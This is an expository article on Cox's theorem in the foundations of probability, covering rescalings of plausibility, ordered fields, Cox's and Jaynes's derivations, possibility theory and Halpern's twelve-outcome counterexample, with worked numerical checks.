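# Cox's theorem and plausibility in ordered fields: what the derivations of probability establish

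## Degrees of belief, rescaling and ordered fields

Cox's theorem is a result in the foundations of probability about degrees of belief, or how confident someone should be in a statement given certain information. The American physicist Richard Cox published the first version in 1946, and mathematicians and computer scientists have repaired and debated it since. Cox argued that any consistent way of assigning degrees of belief is ordinary probability, possibly on a different numerical scale.

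The claim needs an argument because the rules of probability are obviously true of counts, but a degree of belief need not be a count. Suppose that in 100 days it rains on 40, and that a strong wind blows on 10 of those 40. The share of dry days is 1 − 40/100 = 60/100, and the share of days with both rain and wind is 10/40 × 40/100 = 10/100. Both rules are arithmetic about shares. But a voter who thinks that a certain candidate will probably win next month's election is not reporting a share, since that election happens only once. It is not obvious why the voter's confidence should obey the same rules. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, presents this as an objection that a statistician who recognises only long-run frequencies would naturally raise. He answers it with Cox's theorem, which derives the same rules from properties that one might want in any system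 of plausible reasoning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) cites psychological studies in which people commonly violate the probability calculus. The calculus is therefore a poor description of how people actually think, and using it as a standard for how they ought to reason needs an argument. One of the other main defences of that standard is that someone whose betting prices break the rules can be led into bets that together lose money however the world turns out. Another is that, for any degrees of belief that break the rules, some alternative set that obeys them is more accurate however the world turns out. Cox's argument relies only on how the plausibility of a compound statement depends on the plausibilities of its parts, without using bets or a measure of accuracy.

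### Plausibility and the functions F, S and G

The notation (A|C) stands for the plausibility of proposition A on the assumption C. For now this is a number, and a larger number means a more plausible proposition. It does not yet have to lie between 0 and 1 or obey an addition rule.

Plausibility differs from degree of truth. Van Horn illustrates the difference with a man called Jim, seen sitting at a table. "Jim is over six feet tall" is either true or false, and an observer who cannot tell which may still find it more or less plausible. "Jim is tall" is vaguer, and might be somewhat true even after someone has measured him. Cox's theorem concerns statements of the first kind, which are either true or false.

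For an everyday case of combining plausibilities, Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, takes a candidate for political office. Let B be "she wins the nomination", A "she wins the election", and C whatever the observer already knows. To judge how plausible it is that she wins both, the observer can first ask how plausible the nomination is, which is (B|C), and then how plausible the election is supposing that she has the nomination, which is (A|B and C). Cox assumed that these two numbers settle the matter. In other words, there is a function F with

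(A and B|C) = F((A|B and C), (B|C)).

He made a similar assumption about negation. How plausible it is that she wins the nomination fixes how plausible it is that she doesn't, through a function S:

(not B|C) = S(B|C).

Later writers often add a function G for "or", restricted to propositions that exclude each other, such as "she wins the nomination" and "her rival wins the nomination":

(A or B|C) = G((A|C), (B|C)), where A and B cannot both be true given C.

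G(x, y) is defined only where y is at most S(x). If A and B exclude each other, then B implies "not A", so B can be no more plausible than "not A".

The existence of F, S and G is already a substantial assumption. Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, call it Sufficiency. Under this assumption, a proposition's plausibility value is all one needs to know about its uncertainty to combine it with others. Two propositions with the same value are therefore interchangeable as inputs, no matter how different the evidence for them is.

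F cannot use the simpler-looking inputs (A|C) and (B|C), because they do not determine the plausibility of the conjunction. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once. If A is "heads" and B is "tails", the two are equally plausible and their conjunction is impossible. If A and B are both "heads", the inputs have the same values as before, but the conjunction is as plausible as "heads" itself. F would have to give two different outputs for the same inputs. Van Horn considers nine possible lists of inputs and rules out five by arguments of roughly this kind. He admits that no completely compelling reason decides among the remaining four, of which Cox's is the simplest.

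### The rules of probability

If plausibilities are probabilities, the three functions are familiar. F is multiplication, which gives the product rule:

P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C).

S(x) is 1 − x, which gives the sum rule:

P(A|C) + P(not A|C) = 1.

And G is addition. For exclusive A and B,

P(A or B|C) = P(A|C) + P(B|C).

This last property is finite additivity, so called because repeated use extends it to any finite number of exclusive propositions. (The standard axioms, due to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, go further and require it for infinite sequences as well.)

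Finite additivity is not an independent rule. Cox derived it from the other two, and a short version of the derivation runs as follows. For any X and Y, the product rule gives

P(X and Y|C) + P(X and not Y|C) = P(X|C) × [P(Y|X and C) + P(not Y|X and C)],

and by the sum rule the bracket is 1, so the two terms on the left add up to P(X|C). Now let X be "A or B" and let Y be A. Since A and B exclude each other, "X and Y" is just A and "X and not Y" is just B, which is the result. A theorem that pins down F and S has therefore pinned down G too.

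Cox used the example of the candidate to show how much of this reasoning people do without noticing. Someone remarks that at least three rivals are more likely than she is to get the nomination, and that even if nominated she would have no better than an even chance of election. Only one of the four can be nominated, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and hers, the smallest, is below 1/4. Her chance of election if nominated is at most 1/2, so her chance of taking office is below 1/8. The odds against her are therefore more than 7 to 1, although the speaker gave no exact probability.

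### The same beliefs in odds

That answer came in odds, which are a good way to express plausibility. If p is a probability, the odds in favour are x = p/(1 − p), so p = x/(1 + x). An even chance has odds of 1, a probability of 3/4 has odds of 3, impossibility has odds of 0, and certainty has infinite odds. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, uses a similar ratio to compare two rival explanations of the evidence, dividing the probability of one by that of the other.

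Someone who had only ever used odds would have different combination rules. Negation swaps p and 1 − p, which turns the fraction upside down:

S(x) = 1/x.

For conjunction, take odds x and y. The corresponding probabilities are x/(1 + x) and y/(1 + y), and their product is xy/((1 + x)(1 + y)). Dividing this by one minus itself turns it back into odds:

F(x, y) = xy/((1 + x)(1 + y) − xy) = xy/(1 + x + y).

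The same procedure gives G(x, y) = (x + y + 2xy)/(1 − xy) for exclusive propositions.

We can check all three with two fair coins. The odds of heads are 1 on each coin, whatever the other shows. So the odds of two heads are F(1, 1) = 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3, which is a probability of (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4, as it should be. The odds of not getting two heads are S(1/3) = 3, a probability of 3/4. Two tails also have odds of 1/3, so the odds that the coins match are G(1/3, 1/3) = (2/3 + 2/9)/(1 − 1/9) = 1, a probability of 1/2.

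When plausibility is measured in odds, the product rule becomes xy/(1 + x + y), which is hard to recognise. The difference is only one of notation, because someone who thinks in odds and someone who thinks in probabilities agree about which propositions are more plausible than others and what follows for any compound proposition.

A change of notation like this is a rescaling: an order-preserving, one-to-one change of the numbers that express plausibility. If g is the rescaling, then to combine two values on the new scale one translates them back to the old scale, applies the old F, and translates the answer forward again. Cox compared the choice of scale to measuring the pitch of a staircase, which one builder may give as an angle and another as the ratio of a step's height to its width. The stairs are equally steep either way. His own examples of alternative scales include the square of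 the probability and its logarithm. Here they are beside the other two, with the coins as a check:

| Scale | One head | F(x, y) | S(x) | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 1/2 | xy | 1 − x | 1/4 |
| Odds, p/(1 − p) | 1 | xy/(1 + x + y) | 1/x | 1/3 |
| Square, p² | 1/4 | xy | (1 − √x)² | 1/16 |
| Logarithm, ln p | −0.69 | x + y | ln(1 − eˣ) | −1.39 |

In the row for squares, F is ordinary multiplication and certainty has the value 1, but the values are not probabilities, because a fair coin gets 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails. So the product rule alone does not fix the scale. Cox found that any positive power of the probabilities would satisfy the rule, and for convenience he chose the power that makes S(x) = 1 − x.

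It follows that no theorem of this kind can show that degrees of belief must be probabilities. The requirements concern order and the logical words "and", "or" and "not", and a system that meets them in probabilities still meets them when rewritten in odds. At most, such a theorem can establish uniqueness up to a change of scale. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, the computer scientist Halpern states the conclusion as an isomorphism with probability, meaning that some continuous, one-to-one function g turns the plausibilities into a probability measure that obeys the product rule. The same g must work for the whole system, because choosing a different one for each proposition would make the claim empty.

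Even with that freedom, the claim excludes some measures of plausibility. Halpern cites an example by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in which S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y, so a conjunction is exactly as plausible as its less plausible part. Then F(x, x) = x for every x, and relabelling the values cannot change that. Multiplication satisfies x × x = x only for 0 and 1, so no rescaling turns one rule into the other. The example is therefore a real alternative to probability, and a theorem that excludes it must place some further requirement on F.

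### Where the values live

So far the plausibilities have all been real numbers (with infinity added for odds). One commitment this brings, as Halpern notes, is that the plausibilities of any two propositions can be compared, because two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. An order with this property is called total, while a partial order may contain pairs that cannot be compared. Suppose that someone gives each plausibility as a range, and counts one range as lower than another only if all of it lies below the other. Then 0.1 to 0.2 is lower than 0.3 to 0.6, but 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.6 overlap, so neither is lower.

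The other commitment is to a particular arithmetic. The product and sum rules need values that one can multiply, add and subtract, and conditional probabilities also need division. The real numbers allow all this, but so do other systems. The general notion is an ordered field, which is a number system with a total order and with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) that obey the usual laws of arithmetic. The order must satisfy two conditions: if a is less than b, then a + c is less than b + c for every c, and the product of two positive elements is positive.

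The rational numbers (fractions) and the real numbers are both ordered fields, but the reals include numbers that the rationals do not. For example, if two independent events are equally probable and have a joint probability of 1/2, each has probability 1/√2, which is real but not rational. The whole numbers are not a field because 1 divided by 2 is not a whole number. The complex numbers are a field, but no order is compatible with their arithmetic, because squares are never negative in an ordered field and i² = −1.

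Plausibilities do not form a field, but they may fit inside an ordered one. Probabilities stop at 1, so 3/4 + 1/2 has no meaning as a probability. A finite set of values cannot be an ordered field either, because in an ordered field the sums 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on keep increasing. An embedding is a one-to-one map into a larger structure that preserves the order and the operations. For plausibilities, this means that F becomes the field's multiplication and G becomes its addition wherever G has a value. For example, suppose the plausibilities are odds, consisting of 0, all the positive fractions and infinity. The map that sends x to x/(1 + x), and infinity to 1, takes every value to a rational number from 0 to 1. It turns the awkward formulas for F and G into × and +, and it sends 1/x to one minus the image of x. The conversion from odds to probabilities is therefore an embedding into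 the rationals.

Arnborg and Sjödin aim for an embedding of this kind, but they do not require the field to be the rationals or the reals. This matters for very small plausibilities. An infinitesimal is a positive element smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n, and an ordered field is Archimedean if it contains none. The rationals and the reals are both Archimedean, because enough copies of any positive number add up to more than 1. A real-valued plausibility on the probability scale therefore cannot be above zero yet below one in a million, one in a billion and every other such fraction, but a plausibility in some larger ordered fields can.

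## Cox's derivation of 1946

In *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, Cox (1946) set out to derive the rules of probability without appealing to frequencies. He assumed that plausibilities are real numbers and that there are functions F, for "and", and S, for "not". He also assumed that F has continuous second derivatives and that S has a second derivative. Cox never collected his assumptions in one place, so Halpern had to piece this list together.

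Van Horn found a further, unstated assumption in the paper's appendix. The proof works only if F is strictly increasing in both inputs or strictly decreasing in both, and S is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. The natural choice is an increasing F, which makes "A and B" more plausible whenever one input rises and the other stays fixed, unless the fixed input represents impossibility.

Cox assumes that a single F serves for every subject. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn had doubted that conclusions drawn from testimony, memory, analogy and long calculations all follow the same laws. In his 1961 book, Cox replied that many of these conclusions are conjunctions. For example, the final figure on a bank statement is right only if every addition is right, so a longer statement is more likely to end with a wrong figure. Likewise, a long run of luck at cards is rarer than a short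 one because more hands must be lucky.

### Two ways to bracket "A and B and C"

Another of Cox's examples has three parts. The *Travels* of Sir John Maundeville contains the assertion that Noah's Ark is still visible on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To believe this on Sir John's word, one has to believe C, that he wrote from recollection and did not make it up; B, that his memory was sound; and A, that he or his informants had really seen the Ark. Let D be everything else the reader knows, and write

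x = (A|B and C and D), y = (B|C and D), z = (C|D).

The reader can treat "B and C" as a single proposition with plausibility F(y, z), and then bring in A. The result is F(x, F(y, z)). Or the reader can treat "A and B" as the single proposition. Its plausibility, supposing C, is F(x, y), and bringing in C gives F(F(x, y), z). Both are plausibilities of the same statement on the same evidence, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

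This is the law of associativity, and many simple functions violate it. Suppose F were the average of its inputs, which is a smooth and increasing function. With x = 0.2, y = 0.4 and z = 0.8, the first bracketing gives the average of 0.2 and 0.6, which is 0.4, while the second gives the average of 0.3 and 0.8, which is 0.55. The plausibility of Sir John's story would then depend on how the reader grouped its parts.

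The argument proves the law only for values of x, y and z that some chain of propositions has, but Cox assumed it for all values. Halpern later used this gap to build a counterexample.

### From associativity to multiplication

The next step is calculus. Write F₁ and F₂ for the derivatives of F with respect to its first and second inputs, and let u = F(x, y) and v = F(y, z). The law now reads F(x, v) = F(u, z). Differentiating it with respect to x, and then with respect to y, gives

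F₁(x, v) = F₁(u, z) F₁(x, y)

F₂(x, v) F₁(y, z) = F₁(u, z) F₂(x, y).

Let R stand for the ratio F₂/F₁. Dividing the second equation by the first gets rid of u:

R(x, v) F₁(y, z) = R(x, y).

Multiplying both sides by R(y, z) gives a companion equation:

R(x, v) F₂(y, z) = R(x, y) R(y, z).

In the first of this pair, z does not appear on the right, so the derivative of the left side with respect to z is zero. Now differentiate the left side of the companion with respect to y. The result is the same expression, because the order in which one takes two derivatives of F makes no difference, so it is zero as well. (The proof needs second derivatives for this step.) The product R(x, y) R(y, z) therefore does not depend on y. That can happen only if y cancels, which means that R has the form

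R(x, y) = a H(x)/H(y)

for some constant a and some function H of one variable.

The rest is integration. Putting this form of R back into the pair of equations gives F₁(y, z) = H(v)/H(y) and F₂(y, z) = a H(v)/H(z), or in differentials

dv/H(v) = dy/H(y) + a dz/H(z).

If L is a function whose derivative is 1/H, then L(F(y, z)) equals L(y) + a L(z) plus a constant. Associativity then fixes a. Under one bracketing L(z) enters with the coefficient a², under the other with the coefficient a, so a = 1 (a = 0 would mean that F ignores its second input). One can absorb the constant into L. Finally, let w be the exponential of L, which turns sums into products:

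w(F(x, y)) = w(x) w(y).

So w is a rescaling, and on the new scale F is ordinary multiplication.

The odds of the previous section make a good test because the right rescaling is already known. For F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y), the two derivatives are F₁ = y(1 + y)/(1 + x + y)² and F₂ = x(1 + x)/(1 + x + y)². Their ratio is R = x(1 + x)/(y(1 + y)), which has the predicted form with a = 1 and H(x) = x(1 + x). The integral of 1/(x(1 + x)) is ln(x/(1 + x)), so w(x) = x/(1 + x). The derivation thus obtains the formula that converts odds into probabilities from F alone.

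The constant that Cox kept in his product rule at this stage is the value of certainty. Setting it to 1 is a convention, since certainty is 100 on a percentage scale and 10 when someone speaks of "three chances in ten". The value of impossibility can only be zero or infinity, because if A is impossible then so is "A and B", and w(A|C) must therefore stay the same when multiplied by any other plausibility. The physicist Edwin Jaynes considered both values in a draft chapter, *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), and chose zero, which he could do because replacing w by 1/w turns either convention into the other.

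The smoothness assumption is convenient but not necessary. Niels Henrik Abel studied the associativity equation in 1826, and János Aczél later solved it without derivatives, in a proof that, according to Jaynes, fills eleven pages. In the form Van Horn uses, Aczél's result requires F to be continuous and strictly increasing.

### The equations for "not"

From here on, let the plausibilities be values on the w scale, so that F(x, y) = xy. The function S has to fit in with this. One condition comes from double negation: "not not A" is the same proposition as A, so

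S(S(x)) = x.

This condition is weak because infinitely many decreasing functions satisfy it, including S(x) = 1 − x and S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x).

A much stronger condition comes from calculating the plausibility of one proposition in two ways. In the earlier example of the candidate for office, suppose B is "she wins the nomination" and A is "she wins the election". If y = (B|C) and x = (A and B|C), then the product rule gives (A|B and C) = x/y. The direct way to find the plausibility that she wins the nomination and then loses the election is to multiply the plausibility of the nomination by that of defeat given nomination, which gives yS(x/y).

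The other route starts from N, the proposition that she does not win both contests. Its plausibility is S(x). To be nominated and then lose is the same as for N and B both to be true, so we need the plausibility of B supposing N. Consider "not B" first. If she isn't nominated then she certainly does not win both, so "N and not B" is just "not B", with plausibility S(y). Dividing by S(x) gives the plausibility of "not B" supposing N, and one more negation gives that of B supposing N, which is S(S(y)/S(x)). Multiplying by the plausibility of N completes the second route, and the two must agree:

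yS(x/y) = S(x)S(S(y)/S(x)).

Van Horn's derivation is similar. The 1946 paper gives a more symmetric version of the equation, yS(S(x)/y) = xS(S(y)/x), and Halpern points out that substituting S(x) for x converts one version into the other. Cox assumed that the equation holds for all values, as he did with associativity.

Few functions pass this second test. For example, S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) fails it when y = 1/2 and x = 1/4. The left side is 1/2 × S(1/2) = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. On the right, S(1/4) = 3/5 and S(1/2) = 1/3, so S(1/2)/S(1/4) = 5/9. Since S(5/9) = 2/7, the right side is 3/5 × 2/7 = 6/35. The two sides differ by about 3 percent, so anyone who used this rule for "not" would give the same defeat two different plausibilities.

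To find every function that passes, Cox differentiated the symmetric equation with respect to each variable and then both, and combined the results until the original variables dropped out. What remained was an equation between two copies of one expression, each in its own variable. Since the two variables can change independently, the expression must be a constant, c. In terms of S this says

xS″S = c(xS′ − S)S′.

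Integrating once gives S′ = A(S/x)^c, where A is a constant. Integrating again, with m = 1 − c, gives S^m = Ax^m + B. Certainty and impossibility are each other's negations, so S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 0, which makes B equal to 1 and A equal to −1. The solution is

S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), for some positive number m.

One can check that it works for every m. Both sides of the strong equation reduce to (y^m − x^m)^(1/m).

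### The last rescaling, and squared probabilities

The solution satisfies x^m + S(x)^m = 1. If we define p = x^m, then p(A|C) + p(not A|C) = 1, which is the sum rule. The product rule still holds for p, because the m-th power of a product is the product of the m-th powers.

For a concrete case, let m = 1/2. Then p is the square root of x, so each plausibility is a squared probability, and S(x) = (1 − √x)². A plausibility of 0.36 stands for a probability of 0.6. The negation has probability 0.4 and therefore plausibility 0.16. The two plausibilities add up to 0.52, but S takes 0.36 to 0.16 and 0.16 back to 0.36, as it should. Here are some values for the candidate:

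| Proposition | Probability | Plausibility when m = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| She wins the nomination | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| She does not win the nomination | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| She wins the election, supposing she is nominated | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| She wins both | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| She does not win both | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The two routes to "nominated, then defeated" still agree. The direct route gives 0.36 × S(0.25) = 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09. For the other route, 0.16/0.49 = (4/7)², so S(0.16/0.49) = (3/7)² = 9/49, and 0.49 × 9/49 = 0.09. Someone who used only squared probabilities would never run into an inconsistency, and taking square roots throughout would turn their system into ordinary probability.

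Jaynes argued that the unknown m does not leave a family of rival theories. The only conditions on the function w were that it be continuous and increase from 0 to 1, and if w meets them, so does every positive power of w. Choosing m therefore adds no freedom beyond the choice of w.

### Jaynes's desiderata

Jaynes did more than anyone to turn Cox's calculation into a general case for probability. He imagined building a robot that reasons about uncertain matters, and asked what one would want of it. *The Quantitative Rules* lists three desiderata:

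1. The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
2. Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense.
3. It is consistent.

Consistency requires, among other things, that two ways of working out the same plausibility give the same answer, which leads to associativity and to the equations for S. Jaynes drew more from the desideratum about common sense than its wording suggests. He inferred that F is continuous, since otherwise a tiny increase in the plausibility of B could make that of "A and B" jump. He also inferred that F is strictly increasing (impossibilities aside) and that S is continuous and decreasing.

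He appealed to common sense even in choosing the inputs of F, citing Myron Tribus, who rejected all but two of eleven candidate lists. The remaining two are Cox's choice and the same list with A and B exchanged. Van Horn could narrow his own candidates only to four. He was not convinced by Tribus's objection that some candidates involve plausibilities on contradictory assumptions, because he saw no harm in picking a value for those plausibilities.

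Jaynes concluded from the desiderata that every system that meets them obeys the product and sum rules on some scale. In *Probability Theory* (2003), he described the rules as "determined uniquely by some very elementary – and nearly inescapable – criteria of rationality". The desiderata determine the rules but not the starting values. For example, four propositions can be true or false in 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Given plausibilities for all 16, the rules determine the plausibility of every compound of the four propositions, but Cox's argument does not supply those 16 numbers.

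The strength of the claim depends on what counts as common sense. Jaynes called it "a very innocuous step" to assume that S has derivatives, and added that if the equations had led to functions without derivatives, he would have rejected the whole theory as contrary to common sense. This won't persuade someone whose preferred rule has a corner, where it has no derivative. Philosophers who ask whether the theorem binds every rational believer also have to ask whether each condition that Jaynes attributed to common sense does.

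### Versions that start from "or"

Cox chose "and" and "not" as his two basic operations. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach and Aczél, whom Halpern lists among those who proved variants of the theorem, worked instead with G, the function for "or" between mutually exclusive propositions, so their derivations proceed in a different order.

If A, B and C are mutually exclusive, the two ways of bracketing "A or B or C" show that G is associative, by the same reasoning as for F. If G is also continuous and strictly increasing, a rescaling can turn it into addition. The proof takes more care than for F, because G is defined only for pairs of plausibilities that two mutually exclusive propositions could have. We can then choose the unit so that certainty is 1.

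F is now easy to find. The proposition "(A or B) and D" is the same as "(A and D) or (B and D)". Let x and y be the plausibilities of A and B supposing D, and let z be the plausibility of D. Since "or" is addition on this scale,

F(x + y, z) = F(x, z) + F(y, z).

So for a fixed z, doubling x doubles the output and halving x halves it. An increasing function that behaves this way is proportional to x, so F(x, z) = x k(z) for some function k. If A is certain given D, then "A and D" is exactly as plausible as D, so F(1, z) = z. Therefore k(z) = z, and F(x, z) = xz. The sum rule for negation follows because exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so their plausibilities add up to 1.

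This order leaves no unknown m at the end. The squared probabilities of the last example multiply correctly but do not add, so a derivation that first turns G into addition rules them out immediately, while Cox's rules them out only when it introduces S. This order also makes it unnecessary to assume S, because if G is strictly increasing, only one value of y can make G(x, y) certain, and that value is S(x).

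Reichenbach and Aczél needed a stronger premise than Cox did. They had to assume that the plausibility of "A or B" depends only on those of A and B, whereas Cox could derive the rule for "or" from his other two rules. Changing the functions does not avoid the gap about which values some propositions actually have. Halpern notes that Aczél acknowledged this gap in later work with Zoltán Daróczy.

### Why F has to be strictly increasing

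Dubois and Prade's example, with F(x, y) = min(x, y) and S(x) = 1 − x, satisfies several of Cox's conditions. Min is associative because the smallest of three numbers is the same however one groups them. It is also continuous and never falls when an input rises, and S satisfies S(S(x)) = x.

A small system that uses these two functions has only three values. Suppose that three horses run a race and exactly one wins. A proposition has plausibility 1 if the assumption makes it certain, 0 if the assumption excludes it, and 1/2 otherwise. Negation swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 1/2 unchanged, in agreement with 1 − x. For conjunction, if "A and B" is neither certain nor excluded, then neither input to F is 0 and at least one is 1/2, so the smaller is 1/2, as required. The cases where "A and B" is certain or excluded also work. Both basic conditions therefore hold for every proposition about the race.

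Yet this cannot be rescaled to probability. The middle value equals its own negation, so any rescaling would have to send it to 1/2. Each of the three horses would then have probability 1/2 of winning, and the three probabilities would add up to 3/2.

Cox's proof fails for min when it introduces the ratio R. Where x is smaller than y, min(x, y) is x, so F₂ = 0. Where x is larger than y, F₁ = 0, and R would require division by zero. Along the line x = y, min has a corner and no derivative. Halpern mistakenly describes it as differentiable once but not twice. Requiring derivatives is therefore one way to exclude min. Aczél's conditions exclude it without them, because they require F to be strictly increasing and min is not. Van Horn stresses that this requirement is essential, because min is allowed if F only has to be nondecreasing.

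It is less clear whether that is a good reason to reject min. Suppose that the candidate's nomination has plausibility 0.6, and that news raises the plausibility of her election, if nominated, from 0.7 to 0.9. Under min, the plausibility that she is both nominated and elected stays at 0.6. Many people would say that it must go up, and Jaynes counted this as common sense, but Van Horn acknowledges that others accept only that it must not go down. No rule of logic decides between these views, so a derivation that excludes min relies on its author's choice between them in cases like this one.

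### Axioms that allow min

In *The Geometry of Knowing* (April 2026), the aerospace engineer Moriba Jah makes the weaker assumption. The paper is mainly a mathematical account of how possibility theory, a way of describing ignorance, gives way to probability as evidence accumulates, and Jah applies it to tracking an object in orbit. An appendix gives four Cox-style axioms. First, if A implies B, then B is at least as plausible as A. Second, the plausibility of "A and B" comes from Cox's two inputs through a function F that is continuous and nondecreasing, with F(0, b) = 0 and F(1, b) = b. Third, the plausibility of "not A" comes from that of A through a function S, with S(0) = 1, S(1) = 0 and S(S(x)) = x. Fourth, certainty has the value 1 and impossibility the value 0.

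Multiplication and min both satisfy the condition on F. Jah concludes that choosing between them means choosing between two theories, because multiplication, together with additivity for exclusive propositions, gives probability, and min gives possibility theory.

Possibility theory measures how far the evidence leaves a proposition open. Each state of the world gets a number from 0 to 1, and at least one state gets 1 (or the numbers come arbitrarily close to 1). The possibility of a proposition is the highest number among the states in which it is true. So the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B, whereas the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities if A and B exclude each other. The necessity of A is 1 minus the possibility of "not A".

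But possibility measures do not satisfy the axiom for negation. In Jah's worked example, a quantity lies somewhere between 0 and 1 and there is no information about where, so every state has possibility 1. Let A be "the quantity is above one half". Then A and "not A" both have possibility 1, but the axiom, with S(1) = 0, requires "not A" to have possibility 0.

The problem remains when evidence comes in. After the first observation in the same example, every state from 0.14 to 0.50 has possibility 1, and above 0.50 the possibility falls linearly to 0 at 0.64. "The quantity is above 0.57" now has possibility 1/2 and its negation has possibility 1, so S(1/2) would have to be 1. Then S(S(1/2)) = S(1) = 0, but under the axiom it should be 1/2.

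At least one of A and "not A" always has possibility 1, so the axiom can hold only if the other has possibility 0. The axiom therefore rules out any possibility measure that leaves a question open, although possibility theory is meant to describe ignorance. Using necessity instead does not help, because under total ignorance A and "not A" both have necessity 0, while the axiom requires S(0) = 1. Dubois and Prade themselves said, in a passage that Van Horn quotes, that the possibilities of an event and its contrary "are but weakly linked", and that describing the uncertainty of an event takes two numbers.

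Jah's derivation of the "larger of the two" rule has a separate fault. It rewrites "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)" and applies min to the plausibilities of "not A" and "not B", both on the original evidence. But the axiom for "and" requires the first to be the plausibility of "not A" supposing "not B". The three-horse race is a counterexample to the rule. It satisfies all four axioms with F = min and S(x) = 1 − x. In it, "the first horse wins" and "the first horse does not win" each have plausibility 1/2, so Jah's rule gives "the first horse wins or it does not" plausibility 1/2, but its plausibility is 1.

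## Halpern's counterexample with twelve outcomes

Requiring F to be smooth or strictly increasing excludes min but still allows systems other than probability. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), Halpern constructed a system of plausibilities for twelve possible outcomes that no rescaling turns into probability, although its combination functions are well behaved. S(x) is 1 − x and G(x, y) is x + y. F has derivatives of every order, gives the same result when its inputs are swapped, and is strictly increasing except where an input is 0. The construction relies on the gap in Cox's argument for associativity.

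### Constrained triples

The bracketing argument proves associativity only when x, y and z come from a chain of four propositions, each of which implies the one before it. In the Noah's Ark example, the chain was D, "C and D", "B and C and D", and "A and B and C and D". Halpern calls (x, y, z) a constrained triple if the domain contains such a chain with these values.

With a single coin toss, a chain can shrink from "heads or tails" to "heads", and after that it can only stay the same or become impossible. At least two of the three values are therefore 0 or 1, and associativity is trivial for such inputs.

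With twelve outcomes there are many more chains. Each outcome can belong to none of the four propositions, or to the first one, two, three or four of them, which gives 5¹² possibilities, or about 244 million. These still constrain F at only finitely many triples, whereas Cox's next step was to take derivatives, which requires the law to hold at all the values in between as well. The continuity of F would extend the law to those values if the constrained triples came arbitrarily close to every point, but a finite set of triples cannot do that.

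### The weights

Suppose that exactly one of twelve outcomes will occur, and give each a weight. At first, let the plausibility of A given C be its ordinary probability, which is the total weight of the outcomes in both A and C divided by the total weight of the outcomes in C.

Halpern then makes one small change. Whenever C leaves all of outcomes 10, 11 and 12 possible, a small quantity δ moves from outcome 10 to outcome 11, so that their weights in the numerator become (3 − δ) × 10¹⁸ and (2 + δ) × 10¹⁸. On every other assumption the original weights apply. The table divides the outcomes into four groups of three and gives three plausibilities for each group:

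| Group | Weights | First outcome, given the first two | First two, given all three | First outcome, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

On any one assumption, the plausibilities still form an ordinary probability distribution, because δ only moves weight from one outcome to another, so S(x) = 1 − x and G(x, y) = x + y always work. The plausibilities depart from probability theory when the assumption changes. Someone who knows only that the outcome is 10, 11 or 12 assigns 10 and 11 plausibilities in the ratio 3 − δ to 2 + δ. If that person then learns that the outcome is not 12, probability theory would keep this ratio, but here it goes back to 3 to 2.

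### Why F cannot be associative

In each row of the table, F has to turn the third and fourth entries into the fifth. Now take the triple (3/5, 5/11, 11/19). The second row gives F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19, and then the fourth row gives

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

For the other bracketing, the first row gives F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, and then the third row gives

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.

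If F were associative, (3 − δ)/19 would equal 3/19, which is false for any positive δ. So no associative function, smooth or not, combines these plausibilities correctly.

This does not contradict the bracketing argument, because (3/5, 5/11, 11/19) is not a constrained triple. A chain with those values would have total weights in the ratio 3 : 5 : 11 : 19. The first group provides 3, 5 and 11, but the domain has no outcome of weight 8 to bring the total to 19. If we added a thirteenth outcome with that weight, the plausibility of outcome 1, given 1, 2, 3 or 13, would be 3/19, and that of "1 or 2" would be 5/19. Then F(3/5, 5/19) would have to equal 3/19, but the last group requires it to equal (3 − δ)/19. No function F could satisfy both, so the counterexample depends on the domain having no such outcome.

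### Why a smooth F exists

The counterexample also needs a function F that fits all the plausibilities in the domain. No such F would exist if two chains had the same inputs x and y but required different outputs. The large powers of ten prevent this by keeping fractions from different groups unequal, except where Halpern wants them to coincide. For example, only the chain in the last row has the inputs 3/5 and 5/19, so F can equal (3 − δ)/19 there. The case analysis in Halpern's appendix overlooks chains of this type, including the one the counterexample relies on, but a check of the weights shows that they cause no conflict.

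F must also be increasing, so Halpern chooses δ small enough that if one proposition was strictly more probable than another under the original weights, it is still strictly more plausible afterwards. Such a positive δ exists because there are only finitely many comparisons.

δ has to be very small. Given that the outcome is 2, 10, 11 or 12, the original weights give "2 or 10" a probability of (3 × 10¹⁸ + 2)/(19 × 10¹⁸ + 2). This is barely more than 3/19, the probability of outcome 7 given 7, 8 or 9. For the probability to stay above 3/19 after the change, the numerator can lose no more than 32/19, so δ must be less than 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. A value of 10⁻³⁸ is certainly safe, because two different fractions with denominators below 2 × 10¹⁹ differ by more than the change could offset.

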